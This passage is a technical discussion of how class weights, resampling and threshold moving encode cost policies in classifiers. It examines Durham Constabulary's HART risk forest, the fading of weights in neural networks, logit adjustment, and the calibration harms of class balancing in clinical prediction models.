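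Class proportions therefore can't exactly express every policy that consistency allows. With three classes, consistency leaves four of the five cost ratios free, while an exact match leaves only two free.

When the costs are inconsistent, Zhou and Liu train a separate classifier for each pair of classes, set the class weights for that pair alone, and let the classifiers vote. This doesn't guarantee the decision with the lowest expected cost either. For suspect A under the original policy, perfect classifiers would choose high over moderate (by 0.5 to 0.3) and high over low (by 2.5 to 0.9), so high wins the vote even though moderate has a lower expected cost.

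Zhou and Liu compared their method with row totals on 20 datasets, using C4.5 trees and randomly generated costs between 1 and 10. When the costs were consistent, row totals lowered the total cost by an average of about 7 percent compared with an unweighted tree, and the new method lowered it by about 13 percent. With inconsistent costs, the reductions were about 4 and 10 percent. The new method was significantly better than row totals on 13 of the 20 datasets for each kind of cost. But with inconsistent costs, it raised the total by 23 percent on a dataset whose classes had 166, 368 and 6,666 cases. The experiments compared the method only with row totals and unweighted trees, so they do not show how close it came to the lowest possible cost.

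### Three forecasts for custody officers in Durham

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced a three-outcome forest at a police station to help custody officers decide whether to hold people after an arrest, release them on bail, prosecute them or deal with them out of court. Geoffrey Barnes, who had worked on the Philadelphia models, built the tool with the force, and it was named the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). According to the University of Cambridge, where Barnes worked, the researchers installed it in mid-2016.

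The middle category mattered to Durham because the force wanted to find moderate-risk suspects for Checkpoint, a programme that offers an alternative to prosecution and tries to address the causes of offending. A forecast that only separated serious offenders from everyone else could not have identified the moderate-risk group.

Urwin's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), describes and tests the model. Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and Barnes supervised the thesis. HART was trained on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, each with 34 predictors, mostly about the suspect's past offending. High risk meant a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. Moderate risk meant only less serious offending in that period, and low risk meant no offending.

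Each of the forest's 509 trees votes for one of the three outcomes, and the outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast, even without a majority. In one of Urwin's case studies, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. The forecast was therefore low, although 311 trees had voted for some kind of new offence. Police later arrested the suspect for grievous bodily harm and for arson with intent to endanger life, and a court found the suspect not guilty. The 115 votes for high risk did not affect the forecast, however harmful it might be to overlook a serious offender.

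Urwin ran the forest on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which Barnes had not used to build it, and compared the forecasts with what happened over the next two years. The table gives each result as a percentage of all custody events in the period. The 2008–2012 figures are out-of-bag estimates.

| | Actually high | Actually moderate | Actually low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012: forecast high | 8.12 | 6.80 | 1.80 | 16.72 |
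| 2008–2012: forecast moderate | 2.25 | 34.09 | 12.19 | 48.53 |
| 2008–2012: forecast low | 0.82 | 7.65 | 26.28 | 34.75 |
| 2013: forecast high | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| 2013: forecast moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
| 2013: forecast low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |

Overall accuracy fell from 68.5 percent in the construction data to 62.8 percent in 2013. The share of serious offenders that the forest identified fell much more steeply, from 73 percent to 53 percent. The share of people forecast as high risk who went on to a serious offence fell from 49 percent to 34 percent.

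Urwin attributes much of the decline to a change in offending, because recorded violence and sexual offences were rising. But the share of suspects who committed a serious offence rose only from 11.2 to 11.9 percent. Another possible cause is that the same people appear in the data repeatedly, as in Philadelphia.

### Did the forest become more cautious?

Urwin calls an error cautious if the forecast was too high and dangerous if it was too low. Adding up the cells gives 20.79 percent cautious errors and 10.72 percent dangerous ones at construction, a ratio of 1.94. In 2013 the figures were 25.79 and 11.42 percent, a ratio of 2.26. (Urwin's discussion gives the second ratio as 2.56, which is a slip, and one formula in the thesis's list of ratios names the wrong cell.)

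The forest was the same in both periods, with the same trees and the same rule for counting votes. Only the suspects and their outcomes had changed. Urwin nevertheless concludes that the model became more cautious in response to the new conditions, and attributes this to the cost ratios built into it. Although the combined ratio rose, the number of false positives per false negative for the high-risk class alone fell from 2.80 to 2.18.

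The combined ratio rose mainly because of errors between the two lower classes. More than half of the cautious errors in 2013 were moderate forecasts for people who did not offend at all. Meanwhile, the share of suspects who were forecast as moderate but committed a serious offence rose from 2.25 to 4.88 percent. Urwin reports this as a 54 percent increase, after dividing the difference by the later figure. The usual method of dividing by the earlier figure gives 117 percent.

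### What "98% sure" means

For Durham, the worst error was to forecast low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence. Urwin writes that the force could be "98% sure the worst-case scenario will not happen" if officers followed the forecasts. Barnes told the University of Cambridge that the system was "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error".

The percentage covers only people whom the forest forecast as low risk. In 2013 there were about 4,550 such forecasts. A serious offence followed 108 of them, or 2.4 percent, so the other 97.6 percent were correct in the sense that no serious offence followed. Low-risk labels given out at random would have been correct in this sense 88 percent of the time, because 88 percent of all suspects committed no serious offence. The forest's forecasts were a real improvement on that.

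The 98 percent figure also leaves out most of the serious offenders whom the forest missed. Serious offences followed 1,765 custody events in 2013. The forest had forecast high risk in 931 of them, moderate risk in 726 and low risk in 108. The 726 moderate forecasts don't affect the figure, even though moderate-risk suspects were the ones Durham wanted to consider for an alternative to prosecution. Of the suspects with a moderate forecast, 9.6 percent committed a serious offence, compared with 4.6 percent in the construction data. That is not far below the 11.9 percent among all suspects in 2013.

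Simply making fewer low-risk forecasts can also raise the figure. A forest that never forecast low risk would avoid the worst error every time.

A fuller assessment would put a cost on each kind of error. With the invented costs from the start of this section, HART's errors in 2013 total about 57 units per 100 suspects, compared with 64 if everyone were forecast as moderate risk. The worst error accounts for only about seven of the 57 units, even at a cost of 10 units each time, because it is rare. Durham's own costs could give a very different result.

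Another difficulty is that an arrest counted as an offence in the outcome data. Urwin examined three of the 108 worst errors in detail, two of them chosen at random. Police took no further action in two of the cases, and in the third a court found the suspect not guilty. Three cases are weak evidence about the other 105, but some of the "serious offenders" may have committed no serious offence.

### How the ratios were set

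Urwin says that the force decided the cost ratios, and Barnes says that the researchers built the system in consultation with the police. Urwin reports the model's resulting error ratios, but not the cost ratios Durham asked for or the class proportions in the trees' samples. Barnes and Hyatt don't give class proportions for the Philadelphia models either. Readers of the two documents can therefore check how often each error occurred, but not what policy the forests were trained to follow.

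*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) examines HART from a legal perspective. It argues that public bodies should be able to use unproven algorithms in a controlled and time-limited way, and proposes ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police forces.

In Philadelphia, Barnes and Hyatt discarded at least 30 forests, as they tried different costs and predictors, on the way to the three that the probation department used. The final error ratios look much like Durham's:

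| | Philadelphia Model C, construction | HART, construction | HART, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per false negative, high risk | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| False positives per false negative, moderate risk | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| False positives per false negative, low risk | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cautious errors per dangerous error | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| High forecasts for actual lows, per low forecast for an actual high | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

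Urwin, like Barnes and Hyatt, calls these error ratios cost ratios. An agency can't choose the first three independently. In any class, false positives exceed false negatives by the number of people forecast to be in the class minus the number actually in it, because both totals include the correct forecasts. HART forecast high risk for 16.7 percent of the construction cases when 11.2 percent were high risk, so false positives for that class exceeded false negatives by 5.5 percent of the cases. If a forest forecasts one class too often, it must forecast another too rarely, so a ratio above one for high risk requires a ratio below one for at least one other class.

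Philadelphia's probation department set a limit on its high-risk group and wanted 25 to 30 percent of its cases in the moderate group and the rest in the low-risk group. An engineer can usually find class proportions that produce a chosen split, but this fixes both of the proportions that can be chosen freely, since the three must sum to one. Nobody can then trade one of the six kinds of error against another without changing the caseloads or the model.

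The department's policy depended on how it defined the outcomes as well as on the class proportions, and it could change what counted as high risk. If it had forecast five years ahead instead of two, the share of cases that were actually high risk would have exceeded its caseload limit of about 15 percent. The forest could then have stayed within the limit only if the serious offenders it missed outnumbered the people it wrongly flagged, which the leaders would not accept. Adding burglary and simple assault to the serious offences would also have enlarged the high-risk group.

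### Officers' forecasts and the end of HART

Urwin also compared HART with the custody officers' own judgement. Between September and November 2016, officers predicted whether police would rearrest adult suspects within two years and whether any of the new offences would be serious. They did this without seeing the model's forecast. Urwin had forecasts from both the officers and the model for 888 custody events.

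| | Forecast high | Forecast moderate | Forecast low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody officers | 6.4% | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| HART | 15.1% | 56.6% | 28.3% |

HART and the officers agreed in 56 percent of cases, but forecasts with the same totals would agree about 45 percent of the time by chance. They agreed least about high risk. When HART forecast high risk, the officer did too in only about one case in ten.

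Urwin suggests that officers may have had no cost ratio in mind and chose the middle category to avoid a serious mistake in either direction. If about 12 percent of these suspects went on to commit a serious offence, as in 2013, officers who forecast high risk for 6 percent must have missed serious offenders more often than they wrongly flagged other suspects. That doesn't prove they cared less about misses, since counting all errors equally also leads to few high-risk forecasts.

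*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports Barnes's preliminary findings from a longer comparison, which covered people whom police brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers 52.2 percent. The difference was larger for low-risk forecasts, of which 78.8 percent of HART's and 66.5 percent of the officers' were correct. HART's builders designed its forest to make extra errors on the side of caution, so overall accuracy is a poor test of it, and the near tie doesn't settle which forecasts were more useful.

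Thompson also writes that HART identified as high risk 89.8 percent of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, against 81.2 percent for the officers. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. HART found only 53 percent of serious offenders in 2013, and officers who forecast high risk for about 6 percent of suspects could not have found 81 percent of a group that made up about 12 percent. The percentages would be plausible if they counted forecasts of either high or moderate risk. They would then measure how often HART and the officers avoided the worst error, a low-risk forecast for someone who goes on to commit a serious offence, and the officers would have made that error nearly twice as often as HART.

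Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended. According to Thompson, the force stopped because of the resources it would have needed to keep refining and refreshing the model under proper ethical and legal oversight.

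## Does the method still work in neural networks?

A large neural network can learn to classify every training case correctly, and after that, class weights have little influence on the classifier it becomes. The equivalence between weights and costs relied on the learner having to get some cases wrong. In the earlier group of fifty look-alikes, the weights determine whether a learner misclassifies the ten positives or the forty negatives. But no two X-rays match in every pixel, and a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, can use irrelevant details to tell all fifty apart and label each one correctly. There are then no errors for the weights to shift from one class to the other. Weights have no effect on the pure leaves of an unpruned tree for the same reason.

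### What a weight does when there are no errors left

A network for two classes computes a score for each case and flags the case if the score is above zero. Write *z* for the score of a positive, or minus the score of a negative, so that *z* is above zero whenever the network is right. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*z*)), also called cross-entropy. For a case well on the right side, this is almost exactly e^(−*z*). The argument then has four steps:

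1. Once every training case is on the right side, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every case. There is no best set of scores, so training keeps making them larger.
2. As the scores grow, almost all the remaining loss comes from the cases nearest the boundary, because e^(−*z*) shrinks faster for the others.
3. A weight of five changes a case's loss to 5e^(−*z*), which equals e^(−(*z* − 1.61)), because log 5 is 1.61. The weight therefore does the same as subtracting 1.61 from *z*.
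4. The 1.61 stays fixed while the scores grow without limit, so it matters less and less. The boundary ends up where it would have been without weights, as far as possible from the nearest cases on both sides. This is the maximum-margin boundary.

Suppose 900 negatives all have the value 0 on a single feature and 100 positives all have the value 10. The model multiplies the distance from its boundary by a slope, which grows during training. For each slope, the table gives the boundary with the lowest loss:

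| Slope | Typical size of scores | Boundary without weights | Boundary with a weight of five on positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.10 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 20 | 5.27 | 5.07 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.05 | 5.01 |

All six boundaries classify the 1,000 training cases perfectly. They differ only for new people who fall in the gap. At a slope of 1, the weighted model flags someone with a value of 5.5 and the unweighted model does not. At a slope of 4, both flag that person.

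*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter version of the argument. Giving a case a weight of five is the same as including five copies of it, and the maximum-margin boundary depends on where the cases are, not on how many share a position. Oversampling therefore fails for the same reason as weighting. The proof is for linear classifiers, but *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the theory to deep networks.

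The effect of a weight can fade very slowly. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in an idealised form of training, a linear model's parameters grow with the logarithm of training time. Doubling the model's scores therefore means roughly squaring the training time, for example from 150 steps to more than 20,000. In practice, how much a weight matters depends on when the engineer stops training.

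### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the problem in practical networks before Xu and colleagues explained it. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained nine networks with each of 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

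Early in training, the share of test pictures that a network labeled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. By the end, Byrd and Lipton could not distinguish the results of most weightings from those of unweighted training. On average, 82 percent of the 17 weightings gave a test picture the same label, while networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78 percent of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because Byrd and Lipton let the nine networks for each weighting vote before computing the first figure, which removes some randomness. Still, it suggests that the weights did not have a large effect.

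Costs shouldn't change the best label for a clear picture, so the weights might have had no effect because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart. To rule this out, Byrd and Lipton gave 5 percent of the training pictures in each class the wrong label. A picture that looked like a cat then had a 5 percent chance of being labelled a dog, and by the threshold formula any weight above 19 on dogs should make "dog" the answer with the lower expected cost for every picture. Yet weights as large as 256 made no meaningful difference, because the networks had memorised the wrong labels too.

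L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, probably because it stops the scores from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores this way, and it restored none of the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of the effect in a deeper network, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Stopping training early also preserved some of the effect, because the weights do affect the classifier early in training.

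These remedies may make the classifier more cautious, but they don't restore the link between the weight and the policy. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the strength of an L2 penalty to get a desired weighting. If officials choose a ratio of five to one and an engineer enters a weight of five, the trained network's policy still depends on that penalty and on the number of epochs, which the officials probably didn't discuss.

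### Why deleting cases can still work

Byrd and Lipton also deleted some pictures of one class. The resulting networks assigned noticeably more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo this. Deletion and weighting can set the same training prior, but only deletion changed the decisions in this experiment.

Deleting negatives can move the boundary because it changes where the training cases are. It would have no effect in the example above, where all the negatives are at exactly 0, but in real data their positions vary. Deleting four fifths of the negatives at random has an 80 percent chance of removing the one nearest the positives. The gap then widens on that side and the boundary moves towards the negatives, so the classifier flags more people. How far the boundary moves depends on how thinly the negatives are spread at the edge of their cluster.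 Elkan's formula is not guaranteed to give the right number of negatives here.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found another reason to delete cases. They studied groups within classes, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Most waterbirds in their training data appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of the images correctly by recognising the background. They propose that, among the ways to fit the training data perfectly, training favours the one that requires memorising the fewest individual cases.

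Suppose that 1,900 of 2,000 photographs of birds have the expected background and 100 do not. A network that uses the background has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that uses the bird's shape, which is harder to see, might misjudge 10 percent and have to memorise 200. Training therefore favours the background. Giving the 100 exceptions 19 times the weight doesn't help, because there are still 100 of them to memorise. Deleting all but 100 of the ordinary photographs does help, because a network that uses the background still has to memorise 100 exceptions, but one that uses the shape has to memorise only 20.

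Sagawa and colleagues tested this on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. When the groups were weighted in training, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the group it classified worst, while the largest networks misclassified more than 60 percent of theirs. A large network trained on equal numbers from each group, using 3.4 percent of the training data, misclassified 15.1 percent of its worst group and had an average error of 11.1 percent.

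That result concerns a shortcut in the data, and deleting cases from a whole class would not remove the shortcut. But it shows that a large network can respond very differently to two methods that are equivalent in theory. Deletion can also do much more harm than it did there. Kini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features of the bird photographs, keeping only 56 photographs from each group out of a total of 4,795. This lowered the error on the worst-classified group but more than tripled the share of all photographs misclassified.

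### Logit adjustment

An engineer who doesn't want to delete data can correct the network's scores instead. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020), Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues describe two versions of this correction. Both apply to any number of classes. The network computes a score *f* for each class *y*, called a logit, and normally predicts the class with the highest score. The correction after training predicts the class with the highest value of

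*f*_*y* − τ log π_*y*

where π_*y* is the class's share of the training data and τ is a tuning constant, equal to 1 in theory. With a training prior of 10 percent, this raises the score of the positive class relative to the negative class by log 9, or 2.20. It is exactly the same as lowering the decision threshold from 50 percent to 10 percent. Menon and colleagues want to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates in each class, which for these data implies a cost ratio of nine. For a cost ratio of five, the engineer would add log 5 to the positive score instead.

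The other version puts the correction into the training loss:

loss = −log [ e^(*f*_*y* + τ log π_*y*) / Σ e^(*f*_*k* + τ log π_*k*) ]

The sum runs over all classes *k*, and *y* is the correct class. The added terms account for how common each class is during training, so the scores *f* don't have to. The engineer then drops these terms and predicts the class with the highest *f*. Menon and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to training an ordinary network with scores *f* + τ log π and then subtracting τ log π. The method is therefore still threshold moving, although training a network this way may lead to a different solution.

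They compared both versions with ordinary training on four image datasets with many rare classes. The table gives the balanced error in percent:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Corrected after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Corrected after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Corrected in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

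Most of the improvement comes from moving the threshold on a trained network, so on these datasets a correctly set threshold is nearly enough by itself. Provost had complained twenty years earlier that researchers didn't check for this.

The best τ differs from 1 because a network's scores are often too extreme to be read as probabilities. This makes it hard to tell what policy τ implies. When Kini and colleagues tuned the loss version on CIFAR-10 data in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, the best τ was 2.25. Taken literally, the correction between those two classes is 100 to the power 2.25, or about 32,000 to one. That ratio is larger than anyone's actual policy would require because it also has to make up for the way the network was trained.

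Putting the correction into the loss doesn't solve the fading problem either. Wang and colleagues note that these additive terms behave like weights, so they lose their effect without regularisation or early stopping. Training can't undo a correction made afterwards, but the same correction moves the boundary less when the scores are larger. In the two-cluster example, adding 1.61 to every score moves the boundary by 1.61 at a slope of 1, but by only 0.08 at a slope of 20. As with naive Bayes, it is therefore safer to choose the correction by testing values on unseen cases than to calculate it from the cost ratio.

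Engineers also need to avoid applying the same policy twice. A network trained on balanced data already has the balanced prior, and logit adjustment would add it again. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an example on CIFAR-100. With logit adjustment alone, the network classified 47.2 percent of test pictures correctly, with accuracy of 62.4 percent on common classes and 26.1 percent on rare ones. Adding class-balanced resampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4 percent, but lowered it to 48.7 percent on common classes and 45.0 percent overall. Similarly, an engineer who sets a five-to-one policy in the data and again in the threshold gets 25 to one, if both work as intended.

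### Losses that don't fade

Kini and colleagues proposed the vector-scaling loss, which stays effective however long training lasts. For two classes it is

ω_*y* log(1 + e^(ι_*y*) e^(−Δ_*y* *z*))

The loss gives each class its own weight ω, additive term ι and multiplier Δ. Setting Δ to 1 and ι to 0 gives the ordinary weighted loss. Setting Δ to 1 and leaving the other two free gives a family that includes the logit-adjusted loss. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, the final boundary depends only on the ratio of the two classes' multipliers, not on ω or ι.

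In the two-cluster example, let Δ be 1 for negatives and 1/4 for positives. The losses on the two clusters shrink at the same rate only if *z* is four times as large for the positives as for the negatives. The boundary therefore settles at 2 instead of 5, four times as far from the positives as from the negatives. Longer training brings it closer to 2, because a larger slope multiplies both distances equally.

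Early in training, while the scores are still near zero, a multiplier of 1/4 acts like a weight of 1/4, which reduces the influence of the class the engineer wants to favour. The additive terms can offset this until the multipliers start to favour that class.

When class sizes in the CIFAR-10 training data declined gradually from common to rare, accuracy on a balanced test set was 71.9 percent with ordinary training, 72.6 percent with class weights, and 80.8 percent with both logit adjustment and vector scaling. When half of the classes were rare, accuracy was 62.7 percent with ordinary training, 67.3 percent with class weights, 78.2 percent with logit adjustment and 79.1 percent with vector scaling. Kini and colleagues chose the settings of the new losses on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which favours a loss with more settings, so the large gap between class weights and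 the other two methods is more convincing than the small one between logit adjustment and vector scaling.

For a linear classifier with an intercept, vector scaling also has the same final effect as moving an ordinary classifier's threshold, because the final boundary is parallel to the maximum-margin boundary but closer to one class. In a deep network, the vector-scaling loss can also change which features the network learns, so the two methods may give different results.

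Wang and colleagues changed the shape of the loss instead. They blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss, and replace it with one that falls more slowly:

loss = 1 / (*z* − (β − 1))^α, for *z* of at least β

Below β, the loss can follow any suitable decreasing curve. With α and β both equal to 1, the loss on a correctly classified case is 1/*z*. A weight of five makes it 5/*z*, which is equivalent to dividing the score *z* by five. Because the weight now divides the score instead of subtracting 1.61 from it, it still has an effect as the scores grow. In the two-cluster example, a weight of five moves the boundary from 7.5 to about 5.7, whatever the slope. With more than one feature, the weights can rotate the boundary as well as shift it, so this fix is not generally equivalent to moving the threshold.

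The right weight still differs from the cost ratio. Wang and colleagues studied two clusters in a space with far more dimensions than training cases, and tested the classifiers on equal numbers from each class. They proved that the error becomes small if the weight is close to the cube of the imbalance. With ten common cases to each rare one, that weight is about 1,000, whereas the usual theory gives ten. In the same setting, if the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one in eight test cases.

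They then trained networks on the celebrity photographs and on 5,000 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, setting aside a fifth of the cat and dog pictures for validation. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Stopping early narrowed the difference because it helped cross-entropy too. When they tuned every method on the cats and dogs, the new loss did about as well as logit adjustment and 2 points worse than vector scaling. But vector scaling reached only 58.6 percent accuracy with settings from the published range, and a wider search added 10 points. A method this sensitive to its settings needs plenty of validation data, which is seldom available for rare classes.

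### Pretrained models and short fine-tuning

Instead of training a network from scratch, many engineers now fine-tune one, which means adapting a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset to their own task. Fine-tuning often takes only a few epochs, so weights may still matter when training ends. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. BERT users typically stop after three or four epochs, but with extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle.

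Class weights are still common in such work, and different formulas for them can imply very different policies. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026), on detecting polarisation in text, uses scikit-learn's "balanced" option, which sets each class's weight to the total number of cases divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of that class. For 100 positives and 900 negatives, the weights are 5 and 0.56, a cost ratio of nine. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) has classes that differ in size by a factor of 225 and uses a gentler formula, (1 − β)/(1 − β^*n*), where *n* is the size of the class and β is 0.9995. If the classes had 1,000 and 225,000 examples, the balanced option would treat an error on the rare class as 225 times as serious as one on the common class, while this formula would treat it as only about 2.5 times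 as serious.

The code detectors train for at most three epochs, and most stop sooner if their macro-F1 on validation data stops improving. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. The stopping rule is therefore part of the policy too, because it favours the version of the network that scores best on macro-F1, even though the weights give the rare class much less importance than macro-F1 does.

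Some engineers keep the pretrained network fixed and retrain only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines how to weight the loss when doing this, using pictures of faces and of planes and trucks. The best weight for treating the two classes equally differed from the one classical theory predicts, the ratio of their sizes, and it changed with the number of training samples. So an engineer who collects more data may have to change the weight to keep the same policy.

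Corrections based on class frequencies have a similar weakness, because the class probabilities a network learns may not exactly match the proportions in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) divides by the average probability the trained network gives each class, instead of by the class's share of the data. This raised the accuracy of ten existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, with two of the methods tested on two datasets. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) replaces the class frequencies with the ratio between the average predictions of a network trained on imbalanced data and those of a network trained on balanced data. Neither change helps if the rare class has too few examples to represent the cases that will come up later, a problem that *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises about logit adjustment.

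According to the survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), systematic ways of adapting large pretrained models to very uneven classes are underexplored. Until there is a reliable formula, an engineer can try different combinations of weight, threshold and stopping time, and keep the one with the lowest total cost on unseen cases at their natural proportions. This takes many cases when positives are rare. With 225 negatives to each positive, a validation set of 10,000 contains about 44 positives, so it is hard to tell whether a network that misses 15 of them is really better than one that misses 20.

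## What happens to the predicted probabilities?

Prior shifting works by making a model's probabilities wrong in a controlled way. In the earlier example, deleting four fifths of the negatives turned a real risk of 20 percent into a score of 55.6 percent. That score leads to the right label for a cost ratio of five, but it overstates the risk.

Suppose the 1,000 people fall into three groups, and the learner recovers the probabilities in its training data exactly:

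| Group | People | Positives | Real probability | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 30 | 5% | 20.8% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% | 35.7% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% | 76.9% |

The scores add up to 309 expected positives, but there are only 100 actual positives. The groups stay in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures only ranking, is identical for the last two columns. A researcher who checks only AUC will not notice the change.

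A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 30 percent of the people given a probability of 30 percent should be positive. Researchers often check this on new cases with three numbers.

The calibration intercept is the amount you would have to add to everyone's predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. The ideal is zero, and a negative intercept means the model overstates risk. In the example it is −log 5, or −1.61, because the predicted odds are five times too high.

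The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too far apart or too close together. Researchers fit a line that predicts the real log odds from the model's log odds, and the slope of that line should be one. If the slope is 0.5 and the model puts one patient's odds at 100 times another's, the real ratio is only ten. In the example the slope is exactly one, because everyone's log odds moved by the same amount.

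The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a positive as 1 and a negative as 0. Lower is better. The real probabilities in the table score 0.080 and the shifted ones 0.128. Predicting 10 percent for all 1,000 people would score 0.090, so by this measure the shifted probabilities are worse than predictions that don't distinguish between people.

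### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied the problem closely because doctors often see a patient's predicted risk and decide for themselves what to do. These researchers balance the classes to correct imbalance, without choosing a cost ratio, but the effect on the scores is the same.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour on or near an ovary. About 20 percent of the tumours were malignant. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to 2,695 of the cases, using the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths in it, and tested them on the other 674. They trained on the original data and on three balanced versions. Two came from undersampling and oversampling, and the third from SMOTE, which creates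 artificial positives at random points between real ones.

The average AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 whichever training data was used. Calibration intercepts were close to zero without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with balancing, so the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold. They would have given a woman with a real risk of 20 percent a predicted risk of about 50 percent.

Balancing increased the share of cancers found at a cutoff of one half. The ordinary regressions had a sensitivity (the share of positives found) of about 30 percent and a specificity (the share of negatives left unflagged) of 96 percent, while the balanced models had sensitivities between 69 and 75 percent and specificities between 74 and 78 percent. But the ordinary regressions did about as well when van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 19.2 percent, the share of malignant tumours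 in the training data. In simulations with 1 percent positives, either method also corrected models that had found almost no positives at a cutoff of one half.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived how the probabilities a model learns from randomly balanced data relate to the real ones, and proposed a correction. They tested it in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, using logistic regression and tree-based models. The balanced models were very poorly calibrated. Models with the correction were generally better calibrated and ranked patients equally well. When data are balanced by random deletion or copying, such a correction keeps people in the same order, so lowering the threshold on the corrected probabilities can achieve any sensitivity the balanced model reaches.

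Changing class proportions affects the probabilities from other learners less predictably than those from logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 kinds of dataset, with 2, 20 or 50 percent positives, and drew 2,000 datasets of each kind. On every dataset they trained 30 models, using each of six learning algorithms with four balancing methods and without balancing. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the models trained without correction. They repeated the comparison on intensive-care records, predicting death within 90 days of admission, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing. Every model trained with a correction overstated the risk.

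The random forest with oversampling was the exception in the simulations and often stayed well calibrated, probably because copying cases has little effect on fully grown trees, as Drummond and Holte found with C4.5. But the same combination overstated risk in the intensive-care data, so it isn't a safe choice.

Carriero and colleagues measured ranking and calibration, but not sensitivity at a threshold. One of their results favours balancing: with 2 percent positives, undersampling raised the median AUC of support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, from 0.71 to 0.84. Moving a threshold can't raise AUC, because it doesn't change the ranking. However, plain logistic regression reached 0.84 on the same data without any balancing, so undersampling had compensated for a poor choice of learner.

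*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) moved from simulations to ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. The outcomes included undiagnosed diabetes, coronary artery disease and death in intensive care, and the rarer class made up between 1.9 and 34.9 percent of each dataset. The team invited the researchers who had built several published models to retrain them with only the class proportions changed. The typical fall in AUC was between 0.002 and 0.01, while the typical rise in Brier score was between 0.029 and 0.080.

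For many of these models, the intercept is almost exactly what the base-rate formula predicts. Balancing multiplies the odds by the number of negatives per positive, so the intercept should be minus the logarithm of that number:

| Data and model | Positives before balancing | Predicted intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
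| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

In the sepsis data, the intercept after balancing was about +2.5, again the size the formula predicts. That model seems to predict survival, the common outcome, so balancing made survival look less likely than it was. One of the models Andersen and colleagues trained on original data, for cardiovascular death, already had an intercept of −3.30. They may have weighted its classes before any resampling, which would make it a poor baseline.

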